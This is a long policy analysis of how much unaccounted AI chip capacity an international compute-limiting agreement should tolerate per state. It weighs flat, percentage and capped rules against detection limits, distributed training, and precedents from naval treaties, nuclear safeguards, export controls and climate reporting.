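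A government can also download a published model and improve it through further training, known as post-training, which takes much less computation than training a model from scratch. A reserve of 100 H100e, the smallest allowance under any of the four scaling rules, would take 29 days to reach MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training.

### What would change these figures?

The estimates may be too low. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format, in which an H100 calculates about twice as fast. Under those assumptions, each H100 does two and a half times as much work as the estimates assume, and about 130 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in 90 days.

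A government could also train for longer. In two years, 40 H100e would reach 10^24 FLOP, and 1,000 would exceed the estimated training compute of GPT-4. MIRI calls a run of that length unprecedented and thinks somebody might detect it.

Faster chips let a state fit the same 1,000 H100e of computing capacity into a smaller building, and they make a reserve of that size cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computation per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, which would cut the reserve's price by more than half in three years.

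Better algorithms could matter far more. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, as in the estimate MIRI uses, a reserve of 1,000 H100e could do three years from now what takes 27,000 today. To keep the danger constant, the parties would have to cut a permitted amount of 1,000 H100e to 37 by then.

Over the same three years, growth in State A's stock could raise its allowance under the percentage rule to about 176,000 H100e. With the better algorithms, those chips could do the work that about 4.8 million H100e can do today.

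The computation needed to reach a given capability may not fall at a steady rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold on its own, or around two years of average progress. MIRI writes that more recent data suggest a much faster trend than threefold a year, but gives no figure. MIRI also expects its agreement to take one or two years to come into force. At the threefold rate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would by then be as capable as one that takes 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

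An agreement that restricted research might slow this progress. A secret project would also have fewer researchers than the whole field, so it might not match the average rate on its own.

### Can scattered chips work together?

The conversion from chips to FLOP assumes all the chips in a reserve can work on the same model. In the usual training method, chips exchange large amounts of data at every step, so they need very fast connections. If that were the only method, a state would have to gather its reserve in one place, and 100 small caches of 100 chips would be much less useful than one site with 10,000.

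Recent work has weakened this protection. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares training on chips in one place with training on chips in separate places. Separating the chips made the usual method more than 10 to 20 times slower, while a method that exchanges data less often ran at about the same speed.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes what it calls the largest collaborative training run of this kind so far. Participants used ordinary internet connections to train a model with 72 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so the run took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or half of MIRI's limit. The model reportedly performs about as well as conventionally trained models of similar scale.

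That is still a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that it is unclear how far such methods can keep up with the frontier. It also describes the sceptics' view that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if these methods keep improving.

Rahman estimates from a simulation that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about three times as much on scattered chips as in one place. If the extra cost came entirely from needing more chips, 10,000 scattered H100e would do the work of about 3,300 in a single data centre, which is still just enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

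After this research, MIRI tightened its definition of the chip clusters that owners must register. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model. According to the paper, such a project is very unlikely to stay secret, partly because many technicians would know about it. That point is more reassuring for large reserves than for small ones, because running a few hundred chips takes far fewer people.

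### How large a site can inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100e if nobody is trying to hide them. The chances fall sharply for smaller sites. If a state is hiding its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

The 10,000 figure is based on a single analysis of satellite images, which identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Scher and colleagues similarly consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

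Inspectors also have many more small sites to check than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 H100e.

Searching for sites of these sizes would enforce a high training limit much better than a low one. A state would need 325,000 H100e at one site to break a 10^27 limit in 90 days, more than three times the size that Koopmanschap and Barten already consider difficult to conceal. It would need only 325 to break a 10^24 limit in the same time, about a thirtieth of the size that inspectors can usually find. An agreement with the lower limit would have to rely mainly on tracking chips, because a search for buildings would miss many of the sites large enough to break that limit.

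State A's allowance of 10,000 H100e is at the limit of what inspectors can detect, and they might miss all of it if State A split it among ten buildings.

### Does the rest of the stock matter?

State A's negotiators could accept all of this and still argue that 10,000 H100e matter little to a country with 10 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI alone had access to about 1.7 million H100e in 2025. According to the same source, a company with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

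State C's government can answer that State A cannot use its 9.99 million declared chips for forbidden training while inspectors are monitoring them, so only its hidden chips give it an advantage. Under the percentage rule, State A would have 10,000 chips available for cheating and State C would have 100. This is why Scher and colleagues care about the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

This argument depends on how well inspectors monitor the declared chips. If they overlook forbidden work on 0.1% of those chips, State A could misuse 10,000 H100e inside its registered data centres. Cutting its hidden reserve from 10,000 H100e to 1,000 would then reduce its total capacity for cheating from 20,000 H100e to 11,000. The parties might gain as much by improving the monitoring of declared chips.

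State A could also leave the agreement openly and use its whole stock. At 40% utilisation, which would be hard to achieve with so many chips, 10 million H100e would reach 10^27 FLOP in just under three days. Another 10,000 from a hidden reserve would shorten that by about four minutes.

The same 10,000 hidden H100e would help a smaller state more. State C would need 292 days to reach 10^27 FLOP with its declared 100,000 H100e, and the hidden reserve would save it only 27 days. A state with 1,000 declared H100e would need 80 years without the reserve and about seven years with it.

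However, a state that leaves the agreement openly warns other governments. Scher and colleagues use "breakout" for an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone can stop it. They want states to gather their chips in known facilities partly because rivals can watch those facilities and, in a crisis, attack them. They acknowledge that allowing chips to exist at all may make breakout too quick. If the world dismantled its chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

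If State A left the agreement and its rivals destroyed its declared data centres, its hidden reserve would go from 0.1% of its stock to all of it, and the rivals would not know where those chips were. Comparing the reserve with the declared stock makes sense only while State A can use both.

A large declared stock could even make a hidden reserve more valuable. State A could test new training methods on 10,000 hidden chips, at roughly the scale of GPT-4, then leave the agreement and use the best method on its 10 million declared chips. State C could test methods on only 100 hidden chips and use the results on only 100,000 declared ones. On this reasoning, the state with the larger declared stock should have the smaller reserve.

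### A halt, a cap and a reporting duty

A full halt, such as the one in MIRI's draft, bans everyone from training a model with more than a fixed amount of compute, so the absolute size of the reserve matters most. In 90 days, State A could use 10,000 H100e to train about 30 models just over the 10^24 FLOP limit, or one on the scale of GPT-4.

Breaking the limit would not immediately put State A ahead of other countries. MIRI's draft allows people to keep using models from before the halt, including many that took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and its low limit leaves a margin for error.

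Better algorithms would gradually use up that margin. In 90 days, 10,000 H100e can do about a sixteenth of the computation that Grok 4 took. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, State A could train a model as capable as Grok 4 with that reserve after about two and a half years. With a reserve of 1,000 it would take about 4.6 years, and with 100 about 6.7. Making the reserve ten times smaller therefore gives the other parties roughly two more years, or longer if the ban on research slows this progress.

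A training cap of 10^27 FLOP is different because developers can openly train very large models below it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that xAI was the only company suspected of having completed a run of that size, and called the claim dubious. A hidden reserve of 10,000 H100e would take eight years to exceed the cap, and a reserve of 40,000 would take two. The parties could allow a larger reserve under such a cap, but this applies equally to State C and State A.

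State A could still use 10,000 hidden H100e to train a model without the licence that both proposals with this cap require above 10^25 FLOP. It would have less reason to do so, since its companies could train better models legally. Scher and Thiergart describe a "performance effect", in which the organisations with the most computing power may stay ahead because they also benefit from new algorithms. A small reserve is less worrying when much larger legal projects are running than when everyone else has stopped.

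Under a reporting duty, developers may train models of any size if they tell the authorities. California's SB 53, for example, imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers of models above 10^26 FLOP. If State A reported a run, it could use a thousand times as many chips, so hiding the run would gain it little computing power. A reserve of 32,900 H100e could produce one model of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, while Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above that size by the start of 2027. Epoch AI also estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a fixed reserve would soon fall further behind.

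State A's argument is strongest here, but it does not cover specialised models. As Rahman notes, a US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A reserve of 100 H100e could reach the lower threshold in 29 days. If such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it would be just as dangerous in a state with 10 million other chips as in a state with none.

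### What would rivals assume?

State B would not know how much of its allowance State A was using. Scher and colleagues expect that if countries submitted chips for monitoring only voluntarily, the US and Chinese governments would each assume the other was hiding some. A published tolerance would give each side a minimum number of hidden chips to assume. State B might plan for State A to have a reserve of 10,000 H100e, or up to 32,900 if it trusted only what inspectors could reliably detect by comparing totals.

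Estimates of smuggling show how much uncertainty a rival might face. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e have been smuggled into China, enough to perform between 9 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. That range runs from just under a 10^27 FLOP limit to five times the limit. These chips are probably spread among many buyers, and nobody has shown that the Chinese government could use them all for one project. But a rival preparing for the worst could not tell from the estimate whether there were enough chips to break the limit.

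State B could respond by demanding more inspections, but under MIRI's draft the United States and China could each veto a special inspection of their own sites. State B could also build a secret reserve to match State A's. That reserve would hold 10,000 H100e, ten times State B's limit under the percentage rule, and if State A suspected this, it would have a reason to hide more chips too.

Under the percentage rule, State B could also catch up legally by expanding its declared stock from 1 million to 10 million H100e, which would raise its allowance to 10,000. Both states would then have the same permitted reserve, but State B would also have ten times as many declared chips as it has now to use if it left the agreement.

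A flat limit on unaccounted chips would give the two rivals equal allowances, so neither would have to assume that the other had a larger legal reserve. But it would not make a full halt safe, because with 1,000 H100e each, both states would have about three times the hidden chips needed to break a 10^24 limit within 90 days.

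## Which rule treats states fairly?

A flat limit would allow States A and C the same number of unaccounted chips, but State A's government would call it unfair because that number is a much smaller share of State A's stock than of State C's. Both governments want equal treatment, but they disagree about whether that means an equal number of chips or an equal share of stock.

### Four meanings of equal treatment

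Equal treatment could mean allowing every state the same number of unaccounted chips, or the same percentage of its stock. It could also mean that every state bears the same inspection burden, or imposes the same risk on others. The table applies these four tests to a flat limit of 1,000 H100e and to a limit of 0.1% of declared stock.

| What should be equal | Flat limit | Percentage limit |
|---|---|---|
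| Number of chips | 1,000 in every state | 10,000 in State A, 100 in State C |
| Percentage of stock | 0.01% in State A, 1% in State C | 0.1% in every state |
| Inspection burden (checks per state) | 29,900 in State A, 299 in State C | About 3,000 in every state |
| Risk to others (FLOP in 90 days) | 3.1 × 10^24 in every state | 3.1 × 10^25 in State A, 3.1 × 10^23 in State C |

Each limit passes two tests and fails two. No compromise could pass all four, because a given number of chips is the same percentage of two states' stocks only if those stocks are equal.

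Which rule spreads the inspection burden more evenly depends on whether governments or companies bear it. The percentage limit gives each government the same number of checks, but companies of the same size can face very different numbers in different states. Inspectors would check about 300 chips at a company in State C that owned 10,000, and about three at an equally large competitor in State A. Under the flat limit, they would check about 30 at each.

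Each rule also distributes risk differently among the states. Under the percentage limit, State C could hide only 100 H100e, while the other two states could together hide 11,000. State A could hide 10,000, while the other two could together hide 1,100. The square-root rule narrows the difference, but State C could still hide only 316, while the others could hide 4,162. Under the flat limit, each state could hide 1,000, and the other two could together hide 2,000.

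Equal computing power is only an approximation of equal risk. A hidden reserve may be more useful to a state with a large declared stock, which is a reason to give State A a smaller allowance than State C. Some governments are also more likely to cheat, but adjusting allowances for this would require judging their intentions.

### State A's case

State A's best argument is that a flat limit could blame it for losses nobody intended. It has more shops, firms and second-hand sales than State C, so more of its chips will disappear without anybody meaning to hide them. If 0.05% of each state's chips go astray in ordinary business, State A loses 5,000 and State C loses 50. A flat limit of 1,000 would then put only State A in breach, even though companies in both states were equally careful.

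State A can add that a flat limit allows several small countries together more unaccounted chips than it allows one large country. Its citizens might reasonably ask why sharing a government should subject them to a stricter limit.

A single government could use all its hidden chips on one project, while several independent governments would first have to agree to cooperate. This argument would be much weaker if those governments were close allies.

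The argument about blame is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't require a larger permitted amount. Few people would let a large chemical company harm more neighbours than a small one because it owned more tanks. The parties could treat an excess as a reason to search, and call it a breach only if the state refused to cooperate or failed to bring the number down in time. State A would not be punished for honest losses, but it would still have to find the chips.

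The argument also applies to fewer chips than State A's negotiators might suggest. If five big companies owned 7 million of its chips, which is plausible given how concentrated ownership is in the United States, the shops and small firms would have at most 3 million. At a loss rate of 0.05%, they would lose 1,500 chips, still slightly over the limit.

### State C's case

State C's government can object that a percentage limit turns an existing advantage into a legal right. State A has more chips because its companies were richer or started earlier. The agreement would allow it more hidden chips too, and would raise that allowance each time it expanded. State C would share the risk but not the benefit.

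Other states might also claim any right that the agreement gave State A. During the 2014 negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme, senior Saudi figures said their country would demand any right to enrich uranium that Iran secured, according to the introduction to Gilinsky and Sokolski's *Is the IAEA’s Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?*. If State B made the same demand about State A's 10,000 chips, the parties would have to refuse it or accept a larger total.

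State A could reply that it won't sign without a larger allowance. An agreement without State A might be worthless, so the others might accept this demand. But that would show only that State A had more bargaining power, and State C would have no reason to call the result fair.

State C's argument also has a problem. A flat limit of 1,000 unaccounted chips is generous to a country that has only 100,000, and its neighbours have no more reason to welcome a hidden reserve there than in State A. To be consistent, State C would have to accept a lower limit for everyone. Nuclear safeguards are a model for this, because they give every state the same small exemption for plutonium.

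### Population, development and past export controls

A populous country could reject both the flat limit and the percentage limit and ask for an allowance per person. If the parties divided a world total of 20,000 H100e by population, India and China would each get about 3,500 and the United States about 840. Dividing by population is a natural way to share something that people benefit from. *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis of US policy by the research firm Rhodium Group, warned that American attempts to ration computing power would meet diplomatic resistance if governments came to see access to it as a universal right.

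People benefit from chips that run hospitals' software or help scientists, and the owners can register those chips. Nobody in India is better off because 3,500 chips are missing. A large population is therefore a reason to allow a country more declared chips, or cheaper access to other countries' data centres, rather than more unaccounted chips.

A poor country may also have weak customs records and few trained officials, so its count may be less accurate than State A's. It can fairly ask for training, money and a later deadline. It probably doesn't need a larger tolerance, because losing track of even 5% of 10,000 chips would leave only 500 unaccounted for.

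A state that was subject to export controls could complain that a percentage limit lets the state that imposed them benefit a second time. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If such controls had kept State B's stock at 1 million H100e when it would otherwise have reached 3 million, a limit of 0.1% of stock would allow it 1,000 H100e of unaccounted chips instead of 3,000.

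The restrictions also keep changing, so any date for measuring stocks looks arbitrary. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began deciding case by case whether to license sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to buyers in China. By November the department was tightening China's access again. Under a percentage limit, each such decision could eventually change China's allowance.

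State B has a reasonable grievance, but a larger hidden reserve would be a poor remedy. State C would bear part of the risk even though it had nothing to do with the controls. The parties could instead let State B buy more chips openly, or let owners of smuggled chips register them without punishment.

American negotiators would also find it awkward to argue now that 10,000 missing chips are harmless because they are a small share of America's stock. The United States justified its early chip controls by arguing that military and intelligence services in countries such as China could use even small quantities of advanced chips.

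### Battleships and soldiers

Governments have argued about ratios and equal limits before. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. Article IV limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships, the largest warships of the time, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The first three limits were in the ratio 5:5:3.

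The American proposal started from the existing fleets, much as a percentage limit would start from existing chip stocks. Japan's negotiators wanted 70% of the American tonnage, not 60%. Japanese naval planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be about 50% stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be 43% stronger than Japan's under a 70% ratio and 67% stronger under a 60% ratio. Japan accepted 60% along with Article XIX, which limited new fortifications in the Pacific.

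In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty. At the London naval conference that followed, it demanded a common upper limit for the largest navies. American negotiators replied that equal fleets would not provide equal security, because the United States had two oceans to defend. Japan left the conference in January 1936, and the treaty expired at the end of that year.

The ratio was only one cause of the breakdown. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931, and its military had gained power at home. The treaty had lasted more than a decade, so an unequal limit can hold for a while. But Japanese opponents of the ratio used it as a simple grievance.

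State A could cite the treaty to support unequal limits on declared chips. The treaty offers much less support for unequal hidden reserves, because its 5:5:3 ratio applied to battleships that everyone could see and gave no state a right to secret ones.

In October 1973, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on reducing forces in central Europe. The main issue was whether to limit troops to a set number or cut them by a percentage. By NATO's count, the Warsaw Pact had about 925,000 ground troops in the area and NATO had 777,000. NATO proposed a common ceiling of about 700,000, which would have required the Pact to withdraw about 225,000 troops and NATO 77,000.

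The Pact instead proposed cuts of equal size followed by equal percentage cuts. If both sides had cut their forces by 15%, for example, the Pact would have kept about 786,000 troops and NATO 660,000. Each side made a proposal that suited it and could be called equal.

In 1976 the Pact reported about 805,000 ground troops, well over 100,000 fewer than NATO's estimate. Two years later it accepted the idea of a common ceiling, but the two sides still could not agree on how many troops the Pact would have to withdraw to reach that ceiling. The talks ended in February 1989 without a treaty.

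A disagreement about the size of a state's chip stock could do similar damage under either kind of limit. Suppose State B declared 1 million H100e, but State A believed it had 2 million. Under a 0.1% limit, the extra million would raise State B's allowance by only 1,000, and State A would regard the whole million as unaccounted for. Under a flat limit of 1,000, the extra million would be a thousand times the allowance. Negotiators might therefore do better to agree on the count before choosing between the limits.

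### The same limit with different inspections

Even with identical limits, inspectors might not treat all states alike. From 2012, Russia and several other countries raised this objection to the IAEA's "state-level concept", under which the agency plans inspections around a state's nuclear activities as a whole. Previously, it had relied more on a standard list of checks for each type of plant. Critics feared that inspectors would judge governments by their politics, or by intelligence from rival states.

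*Acquisition Path Analysis Quantified* (Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2015) gives one method for such planning. It combines a network model of a state with an assessment of the state's strategic choices to design inspections. Two countries with similar reactors might therefore get different inspections if one also had a plant for separating plutonium.

The IAEA replied in two reports to its governing board, in August 2013 and August 2014. It said its objectives were the same for all states with the same type of safeguards agreement, and that only technical factors relevant to safeguards would affect how it pursued them. These factors include the state's nuclear facilities, the quality of its accounting system and its cooperation with the agency. The IAEA also said the concept gave it no new legal powers. The agency's General Conference welcomed the clarifications in September 2014, but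 Russia remained critical.

The reply is persuasive about the principle, since inspectors have good reason to spend more time in a country with more ways to make a bomb, but less so about discretion, because somebody still has to judge how well a state cooperates. An AI agreement could reduce this problem by publishing the factors inspectors would consider and the weight of each. Inspectors might make more visits to a state that made its own chips, and fewer to one whose records had passed several audits.

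The IAEA's defence of inspecting states differently does not support a larger permitted amount for State A, because the IAEA appealed to common objectives and the significant quantity of plutonium remained 8 kg everywhere.

### The same chip limit for India and the Solomon Islands

In January 2025, the Biden administration came close to applying a flat chip limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule, restricted how many advanced chips each country could import. It did not deal with missing chips, so it is evidence only of whether governments would accept the same limit regardless of their country's size.

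The rule divided countries into three groups. Companies based in the United States and 18 allies could generally get chips for use in those countries without a licence. China and other countries under a US arms embargo remained almost completely shut out. Every other country had the same default allocation for 2025 to 2027, a "total processing performance" of 790 million.

This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,840. The allocation was therefore equal to about 50,000 H100e. India has about 1.46 billion people and the Solomon Islands about 800,000, so the allocation came to one H100e for every 29,000 Indians and one for every 16 Solomon Islanders.

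In *The Parting Blow*, the US law firm ArentFox Schiff used these two countries as its example. It predicted that a single allocation for every country would be a "compliance nightmare", but it did not call the allocation unfair. The limit was still far above what India planned to use. In *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000 advanced GPUs?*, the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, put the government's AI programme at 10,000 to 18,000 chips nationwide.

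The division into groups provoked more anger. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle group, and the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) records members' complaint that this split the EU's single market. The European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described the EU as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared countries in the middle group to train passengers "stuck in coach".

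The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) also objected that the rule would hold most countries, including Israel and Singapore, to a fraction of the computing power of a single large American company. It argued that the rule would create a two-tier world and push countries towards Chinese suppliers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the limit as a protection against danger. It wanted to let countries in the middle group develop all but the most advanced AI models, but stop them from building the largest clusters. The tolerance for unaccounted chips should rest on the same reasoning, although the bureau did not apply that reasoning to the United States or its closest allies.

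A country could also obtain more chips than its basic limit allowed. Washington could double the allocation of a government that gave it security assurances. Purchases of up to about 1,700 H100e a year by a single owner did not count towards the national limit, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. A company that met strict security conditions could obtain its own allocation, which rose from about 40,000 H100e in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. Those chips did not count towards the national limit either, according to the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

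Supporters could call the rule fair because countries and companies in the middle group could earn more chips by meeting published conditions. Those conditions are a better basis for differences than wealth, although Washington would have decided who met them. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called for "the world’s AI" to run "on American rails" and did not present the rule mainly as a matter of fairness.

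The rule also set percentage limits for trusted companies from the United States and its allies. Each could place no more than 7% of its computing power in any one country in the middle group, and no more than 25% in total outside the favoured countries. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company with 1 million H100e could thus place up to 70,000 in a single middle-group country, more than that country's default allocation, while a company with 100,000 could place only 7,000.

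According to Rhodium Group, supporters said these percentages would have little immediate effect because they matched where the chips already were. State A could defend a percentage limit the same way, but doing so would confirm State C's complaint that the limit protects an existing advantage.

Under the AI Diffusion rule, chips that an owner lost, damaged or resold no longer counted towards a country's allocation. A country at its limit that lost track of 10,000 H100e could therefore import another 10,000, even if the missing chips still worked. This would be dangerous in an agreement about missing chips, which would need to keep counting each missing chip until somebody found it or proved that it had been destroyed.

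Donald Trump's administration announced the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with its main requirements. The Bureau of Industry and Security criticised the rule for burdening American companies and for downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Some critics wanted to keep the country groups but change them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), another Washington think tank, recommended a version that treated India, Israel and Poland better.

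The rule was short-lived, so nobody knows how governments would have reacted once a large country reached its limit. The early complaints suggest that governments minded being in a lower group more than having the same number as a smaller country. This offers State A's negotiators little reassurance, because a percentage limit would also give some states a higher status than others.

### What each claim can change

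A state can justify a higher permitted amount on fairness grounds only by showing that the extra chips would be less dangerous there than elsewhere. State A's claim about honest losses does not show this, but it does support setting a higher alarm level where State A's count is less accurate, and giving State A a chance to explain a gap before anyone calls it a breach.

The claim that states should impose equal risks favours allowing States A, B and C the same number of unaccounted chips, or allowing State A fewer if its declared chips would make a hidden reserve more useful. State C's objection to turning an advantage into a right supports the same conclusion. Claims based on population, development and past export controls belong in negotiations over declared chips, access to computing and technical help.

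State A's complaint about the cost of inspection is about who pays. Under the flat limit, about 90% of the checks would be in State A, 9% in State B and 1% in State C. The declared chips are divided among the states in the same proportions, so a fee per declared chip would charge each state for the checks it needed. State A would pay a hundred times as much as State C, but its companies would pay no more per chip.

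## Can a tolerance grow with the economy and still rule out a dangerous reserve?

State A wants the permitted amount of unaccounted chips to grow with its chip stock, while its neighbours want that amount never to become large enough for a dangerous training run. A rule can satisfy both, at least for a while, if it lets the amount grow only up to a ceiling. None of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared contains such a rule, so the chip versions described here are invented. Governments use similar rules for greenhouse gases and nuclear material.

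### A percentage with a cap

Suppose each state may have 0.1% of its declared stock unaccounted for, up to a maximum of 3,000 H100e. The cap lowers State A's permitted amount from 10,000 to 3,000 and leaves State B's at 1,000 and State C's at 100. A GDP rule could have the same cap, but at 50 H100e per trillion dollars of GDP, State A would be permitted only 1,500, so the cap would not affect it yet.

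The parties would set the cap by dividing the training limit by the computation one H100e can do in the longest secret run they want to guard against. For a 90-day run and a limit of 10^25 FLOP, that gives about 3,250 H100e, so a cap of 3,000 is just below that number. The table shows the results for three limits, before rounding down.

| Training limit | Cap (H100e) | State A | State B | State C |
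|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 325 | 325 | 100 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 3,250 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

The cap of 3,000 leaves little margin, because a state that trained for 97 days instead of 90 would reach 10^25 FLOP. To guard against a two-year run, the parties would have to lower the cap to 400, or to 160 with the higher utilisation and faster number format that Scher and colleagues assume. At 160, States A and B would each have a tolerance of 160 and State C would have 100, which is almost a flat rule.

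The cap would also have to fall over time. Scher and colleagues write that if the computation needed for a given ability keeps dropping threefold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors need to monitor drops at the same rate. A cap of 3,000 would become 1,000 after one year and 111 after three. With the states' stocks growing 2.6-fold a year, even State C would reach the cap after about 20 months, and all three states would then have the same permitted amount. If algorithms stopped improving, the cap would stay fixed and State C would take about three and a half years to reach it.

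American negotiators would probably be the first to object to a cap of 3,000 H100e. Only a state with more than 3 million H100e would reach it, and by Epoch AI's estimates of where chips are, only the United States has that many, with about 14.4 million. China has about 2 million and would reach the cap in about five months if its stock grew 2.6-fold a year. State C could also object, because State A would still be allowed 30 times as many missing chips as State C.

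### The Paris Agreement's version

The closest working precedent is in the Paris Agreement's reporting rules, set out in the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC) document *Modalities, procedures and guidelines for the transparency framework for action and support* (2018). Countries report their greenhouse gas emissions by category, such as cement production. Paragraph 32 of the annex lets a country leave a category unestimated if its likely emissions are below 0.05% of the national total (excluding land use and forestry) or 500 kilotonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, whichever is lower. Together, the categories left out this way must stay below 0.1% of that total. Developing countries that need more flexibility may use 0.1% or 1,000 kilotonnes, with a combined limit of 0.2%.

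Both caps take effect at national emissions of 1 billion tonnes a year, which only a handful of countries exceed. A hypothetical country emitting 5 billion tonnes could leave out a category of up to 500 kilotonnes, although 0.05% of its emissions would be 2,500 kilotonnes. One emitting 100 million tonnes could leave out a category of up to 50 kilotonnes. Governments have therefore accepted a percentage rule with a cap that affects only the largest emitters.

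But the combined limit has no fixed cap, so the larger country could leave out up to 5,000 kilotonnes in all, and the smaller one 100. A chip agreement that copied this structure might cap the number of missing chips at each company at 1,000 H100e, while State A's national allowance would still be 10,000 and would grow with its stock. Ten companies each missing 1,000 could be as dangerous as one missing 10,000 if all the chips were used to train one model, so the parties would need to cap the total as well.

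A missed source of emissions also does less harm than a hidden cluster. The world emits roughly 50 billion tonnes a year, so 500 kilotonnes is about a hundred-thousandth of the total. It adds a little to global warming, and omitting it makes the national figure slightly too low. A few more chips can let a government do something new, which a few more tonnes of emissions cannot. For example, 325 H100e can break a 10^24 limit in 90 days, but 300 cannot. Nobody can reliably recall a model once copies of it exist, whereas a country can correct a missed emissions source in its next report.

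The Paris rules also rely on goodwill. They call for a "non-punitive" system, and a developing country decides for itself whether it needs the looser limits. Expert reviewers cannot question that decision. Under the same rule in a chip agreement, State C could raise its permitted amount from 100 to 200 just by saying it lacked trained officials. China negotiates on climate as a developing country, so it might claim the same right.

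Two rules from emissions reporting would be worth copying. A country should roughly estimate a source of emissions before treating it as insignificant, and once it has estimated the source properly, it must keep reporting it for as long as the emissions continue. The second rule would stop a state from dropping a group of chips from its register after counting them.

Negotiators could also lower the percentage as stocks grow. A draft UNFCCC text on carbon projects does this in steps for the errors that auditors may treat as immaterial. It allows 5% for small projects, 2% for large ones that cut emissions by up to 300,000 tonnes a year, and 1% for those that cut between 300,000 and 500,000. Oddly, this means a project that cuts 300,000 tonnes could be wrong by 6,000, but a slightly larger one by only about 3,000.

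Negotiators could avoid such jumps by applying each percentage only to the chips within its band, as many countries do with income tax. If the rate were 0.1% on the first 2 million H100e and 0.0125% on the rest, State A would be allowed 3,000 H100e, State B 1,000 and State C 100. These are the same amounts as under the cap, but State A's allowance would keep growing with its stock, reaching nearly 24,000 after three years if the stock grew 2.6-fold a year.

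### What American nuclear plants must detect

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines percentages with fixed quantities in its rules for domestic plants. Part 74 of those rules, *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* (eCFR, 1985), sets its strictest requirements for plants with at least five "formula kilograms" of weapons-usable material. One formula kilogram is 1 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium or 0.4 kg of plutonium.

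At these plants, the standard deviation of the material balance must be below 0.1% of the "active inventory", roughly all the material whose measurements affect the balance. The operator must investigate any gap larger than both three standard deviations and a fixed amount, which is 200 grams for plutonium and 300 grams for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. If a plant had an active inventory of 10 kg of plutonium and a standard deviation of 0.1%, three standard deviations would be only 30 grams, so the operator would investigate gaps above 200 grams. With 1,000 kg, the operator would investigate gaps above 3 kg. The fixed amount keeps small plants from having to investigate trivial gaps, but it does not cap the threshold at large plants.

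A separate rule requires operators to be able to detect a loss of five formula kilograms, or 2 kg of plutonium, whatever the size of the plant. For material in process, they need a 95% chance of detecting a sudden loss of that size from any one processing step, within three working days for the most easily stolen material. For sealed items, they must check random samples that give them a 99% chance of detecting losses of that size across the whole plant.

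AI chips are more like the sealed items. Under the capped percentage, if the permitted number of chips were missing, inspectors would need about 15,300 checks in State A, 4,600 in State B and 4,500 in State C to have the same 99% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

The rules are looser for low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used directly in a bomb. Coleman (2023), an employee of the nuclear company Westinghouse, explains in the guide *Uncertain to Unambiguous* that each commercial fuel plant's detection goal depends on how much uranium-235 passes through it. So the American rules let the goal grow with a plant's throughput for this less dangerous material, but keep it fixed for material that could go straight into a weapon.

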